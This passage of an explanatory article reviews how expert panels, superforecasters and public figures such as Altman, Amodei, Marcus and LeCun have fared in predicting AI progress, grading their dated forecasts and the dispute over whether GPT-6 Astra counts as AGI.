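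Across all the settled questions, the experts were nearly as accurate as the superforecasters, but no better, largely because they expected too much progress in fields other than AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than superforecasters did. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect change, and AI did change.

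Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the program either. Many questions were about things that changed slowly or never happened, which favours simple rules. Still, these results give little reason to prefer a panel's judgement to a trend line for forecasting next year's test score.

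FRI also found no link between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Accuracy on these short-term questions is therefore almost no help in deciding whose views of the more distant future to trust.

### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's respondents did much better, over a shorter period. They forecast where each measure would stand at the end of 2025. The first column of numbers shows the values the survey originally gave them.

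| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld, original version | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
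| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks impressive, but many respondents could draw on o3's results. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who answered after the announcement had much less progress left to predict. The RE-Bench result is slightly uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems.

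Epoch AI looked at the reasons respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents had sensible reasons to expect a score near 90%, such as how hard companies were working on that test, but progress was a bit slower than they expected.

The underestimate of revenue is the most striking error, since these respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. An outdated starting figure explains a little of it. The companies' combined revenue had reached around $6.4 billion a year by December 2024, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic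 about revenue.

Respondents also predicted OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. They correctly expected higher ratings for hacking and autonomy.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's FrontierMath score and disagree by decades about when AI will replace workers, if one of them doubts that the score means much outside the test. The accuracy of the survey's forecasts for one year therefore isn't evidence for its median of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second round that includes questions on how much AI speeds people up. Those questions may separate the two views better.

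### FRI's newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has continued to underestimate models on technical tests. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

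A reader commenting on the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so the forecast error may be smaller than it looks. The direction of the error is hard to doubt, though, because FRI counts the best score, which can only go up.

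The panel then forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so most of the increase forecast for eight months had been recorded in under three weeks. It will be hard to measure how far off the forecasts were at the end of the year, because METR has since replaced its tasks.

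This time, superforecasters were more optimistic than experts. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. Mythos's horizon of three hours is about 1.4 doublings short of that. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, models would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the experts' date implies a sharp slowdown.

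## Dated promises and doubts about AI assistants

Panels and forecasting sites ask everyone the same question, but the predictions most people hear about come from well-known individuals, who choose their own wording and seldom say how to check their predictions. The table grades the main predictions by individuals as of early December 2026. "Undecidable" means that people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether the prediction came true.

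| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023 | AI creates and sells products on its own | Mid-2025 | Undecidable; missed if he meant his $1 million test |
| Bill Gates, November 2023 | Anyone online can have an AI agent as a personal assistant | November 2028 | Not yet due |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI can plausibly do a remote worker's job | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
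| Gary Marcus, June 2024 | GPT-5 won't arrive in 2024 and will still make things up | End of 2024 | Met |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | No deadline | Undecidable |
| Gary Marcus, December 2024 | AI will fall short on a list of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Undecidable as worded; missed on the usual reading |
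| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Language models have three to five years left as the main approach | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents will take about a decade | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
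| Mark Zuckerberg, July 2026 | Agents have advanced more slowly than he expected | No deadline | Undecidable |
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra may turn out to be the first AGI | No deadline | Undecidable without a definition |

### Dates that have passed

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a test of whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. As Fortune (2023) described it, the AI would have to invent a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item online. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, he expected AI to be creating and selling products autonomously within two years.

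In January 2026, half a year after that deadline, Suleyman still called the test the next big milestone he was watching for (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). He evidently didn't think any AI had passed it. But the dated prediction is easier to meet than the test. Suleyman set no minimum for sales, so an agent that designs a T-shirt and sells three has created and sold a product.

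Even the full test would be hard to score, because a single success could be luck. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and 200 people each tried once, at least one agent would succeed about 87% of the time.

In a blog post that NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* dates to 6 January 2025, Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks this prediction plainly failed. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He found nothing that did for other jobs what coding agents had done for programming.

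Programming is a big exception, though. Newport writes as if good coding agents already existed when Altman made his prediction, but Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May. If programmers count as the workforce, agents arguably joined it on time. It is doubtful that they materially changed any company's output that year, since METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The prediction did not come true for office work in general, which is how most people understood it, although Altman said only "may", so strictly it could not have failed.

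Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, gave examples that are easier to check, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Twenty months later, OpenAI was still demonstrating such errands. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a launch video in which the model books a tennis court.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" more carefully. In an October 2024 essay, he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. No public model fits that description. The best ones succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take a person a week, and none did the work of Epoch's staff to an acceptable standard. But Amodei wrote only that such a system could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

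His forecast can't be graded because he said "could" instead of giving a probability. Under one common scoring rule, the penalty for an event that doesn't happen is the square of the probability the forecaster gave it, so a forecast of 30% loses 0.09 points and a forecast of 90% loses 0.81.

OpenAI set a firmer date for its research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the goal to October 2025, when Altman set deadlines for both the intern and the researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern deadline. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the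 result itself.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure, the most quoted in the announcement, doesn't help much because, as eWeek points out, it measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The definition also sets no success rate, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents needed a good deal of human steering, especially on complex tasks. Still, the name isn't absurd, since human interns also need direction and often fail.

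### Dates still to come

In November 2023, Bill Gates wrote that software was "still pretty dumb" and that this would change completely within five years, a deadline now two years away. Fortune (2023) quotes his forecast that anyone online would be able to have an AI assistant "far beyond today's technology". Paying subscribers already have such an assistant if "today" means the GPT-4 of 2023.

Gates also expected that people would no longer need separate apps for separate tasks, and that the agent would make suggestions before anyone asked. GPT-6 Astra can work across several programs on request. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, notes that letting an AI operate the computer is still not a normal part of work for most people. The agents Gates described may well be available by 2028 without being used as widely as he expected.

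Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that a company would take on like a new employee, give accounts and colleagues, and leave for weeks to finish a project. He considered this plausible by 2027. The prediction has almost certainly failed if he meant the start of 2027, but METR's trend favours it if he meant the end of the year. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about three working months by then.

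But that trend covers only tasks whose results can be checked. Epoch's test, which uses its own staff's work, is closer to what Aschenbrenner described, and no model has met its standard. His forecast depends more on whether agents learn to notice what a new colleague would notice than on whether they can work for longer.

OpenAI's automated researcher, due in March 2028, has a similar problem. OpenAI wants it to advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, under human supervision. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, so moving from intern to researcher means taking on work that agents currently do very little of. The phrase "under human supervision" could also cause a dispute in 2028, because a system that relied on its supervisor for every important idea would still be an intern.

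### The doubters' record

Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, complained on a podcast in October 2025 of "overpredictions" in the industry and preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent". He compared a proper agent to an employee or intern and thought it would take about ten years to fix what was missing. OpenAI announced its intern eleven months later. That doesn't necessarily make Karpathy wrong, since he meant something a company could hire for ordinary work. On its own, his slogan could equally mean that agents will dominate the decade or that they will take the whole decade to develop.

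Marcus made one clearly correct prediction. In June 2024 he said that GPT-5 wouldn't come out that year and would still make things up when it did. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it did make errors. Predicting the errors was fairly safe, but many people at the time expected GPT-5 much sooner.

His broader claims are harder to judge. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that language models weren't delivering the promised revolution and probably never would. That prediction has no deadline, and people can disagree about what counts as a revolution. In an October 2025 talk quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he also argued that scaling, the trend for more data and computing to produce smarter models, had begun to fade. The top score on Epoch's index has since risen by 19 points, which counts against him if he meant that progress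 would slow. If he meant only that size alone would stop being enough, the importance of reasoning training partly supports him.

In January 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the current language-model approach as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years later, every leading assistant still has a language model at its centre. The prediction could become impossible to settle, because developers keep adding tools, memory and new training methods, and at some point LeCun could reasonably say that the language model is no longer the central part.

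Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected, but he was measuring them against his own forecasts. In January 2025, he had said that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. If he had that prediction in mind, his disappointment is understandable, given how much AI-written code the maintainers in METR's review rejected. But agents can fall short of his expectations and still advance faster than almost anyone else predicted.

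### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years. By AGI he meant an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though with uneven skill. At Astra's launch on 3 September, according to Axios, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

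Brockman made a more careful claim in other remarks, one that is very hard to refute. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler cites a report in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

OpenAI's charter has a firmer definition of AGI, quoted by Information Age: "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The evidence suggests that Astra doesn't meet it, since Astra fell well short on both Epoch's tasks and AutomationBench, and much paid work is physical. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objects to the definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward.

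After Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own memory features, ARC Prize called the result a step change but declined to call the model AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and ARC-AGI-3 tests this only in small games with fixed rules and a definite goal. Astra also didn't solve the games with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do.

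*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus's first reply, published on launch day, was friendlier than his reputation would suggest. He called the model impressive and felt vindicated because it solved games by writing down explicit symbols for objects and rules, an approach he had promoted for years. He wanted to know how robust this ability was, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and better results where answers can be verified. In Epoch's tests a month later, Astra did best on clearly defined work, which fit his prediction well.

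Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus complained that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. In March, Huang had set a low bar, an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but no agent has done even that. Marcus went back to the ten tasks on which he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, had bet at odds of 10:1. Brundage took the optimistic side.

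gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, reproduces the list. It includes following a new film and knowing when to laugh, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. On 3 September, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of the ten. By 6 September he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

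Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, and few well-educated adults write Pulitzer-calibre books. The charge is half right. The list of tasks dates from December 2024, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra, but several of the tasks are far too hard for a test of ordinary human ability, so failing them doesn't show that Astra isn't AGI.

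Forrester, a consultancy, says that AGI is here, but it prefers its own definition from August 2025. The first stage of that definition is a system that works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd meaning for "general". Forrester also finds that Astra barely meets two of its three criteria and is weak on the third, collaboration.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales proposed a simpler check, which is to look for trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He would be astonished if nobody found any. He is probably right, and such a finding would refute any claim that Astra matches every human ability. But it wouldn't show whether Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, because a system could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work. The dispute as a whole can't be settled because the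 participants are answering different questions, but the best available answer to whether Astra meets the charter's standard is no.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Huang sells the chips that trained Astra. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggests that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, even though Altman calls the term "irrelevant" marketing. VentureBeat pointed out that Gates's post about agents didn't mention his existing stake in personal AI. Money can also affect the evidence companies publish. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* counts five published figures for Astra that OpenAI revised after the launch.

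A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a good reason to look for outside tests, but a poor guide to who is right. The superforecasters of 2022 had nothing to sell, and they still badly underestimated progress in AI. Doubters have stakes too. LeCun now runs a company developing an alternative to language models, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising them.

Statements that go against the speaker's apparent interest deserve a little extra weight. Zuckerberg gains nothing obvious from saying that agents are behind schedule. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while his company was publicising its faster research. However, warning about a product's power can also advertise it.

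Investors lose money whether they expect too much or too little. When US markets reopened after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2%, while the computing company CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), prefers to look at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to bring 10% growth would push them to somewhere near 10%.

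Real rates have climbed three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but remain far below that level. Halperin also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. He takes this to mean that the models disappointed investors. But yields also fall when frightened investors buy government bonds, so the models may have alarmed them instead.
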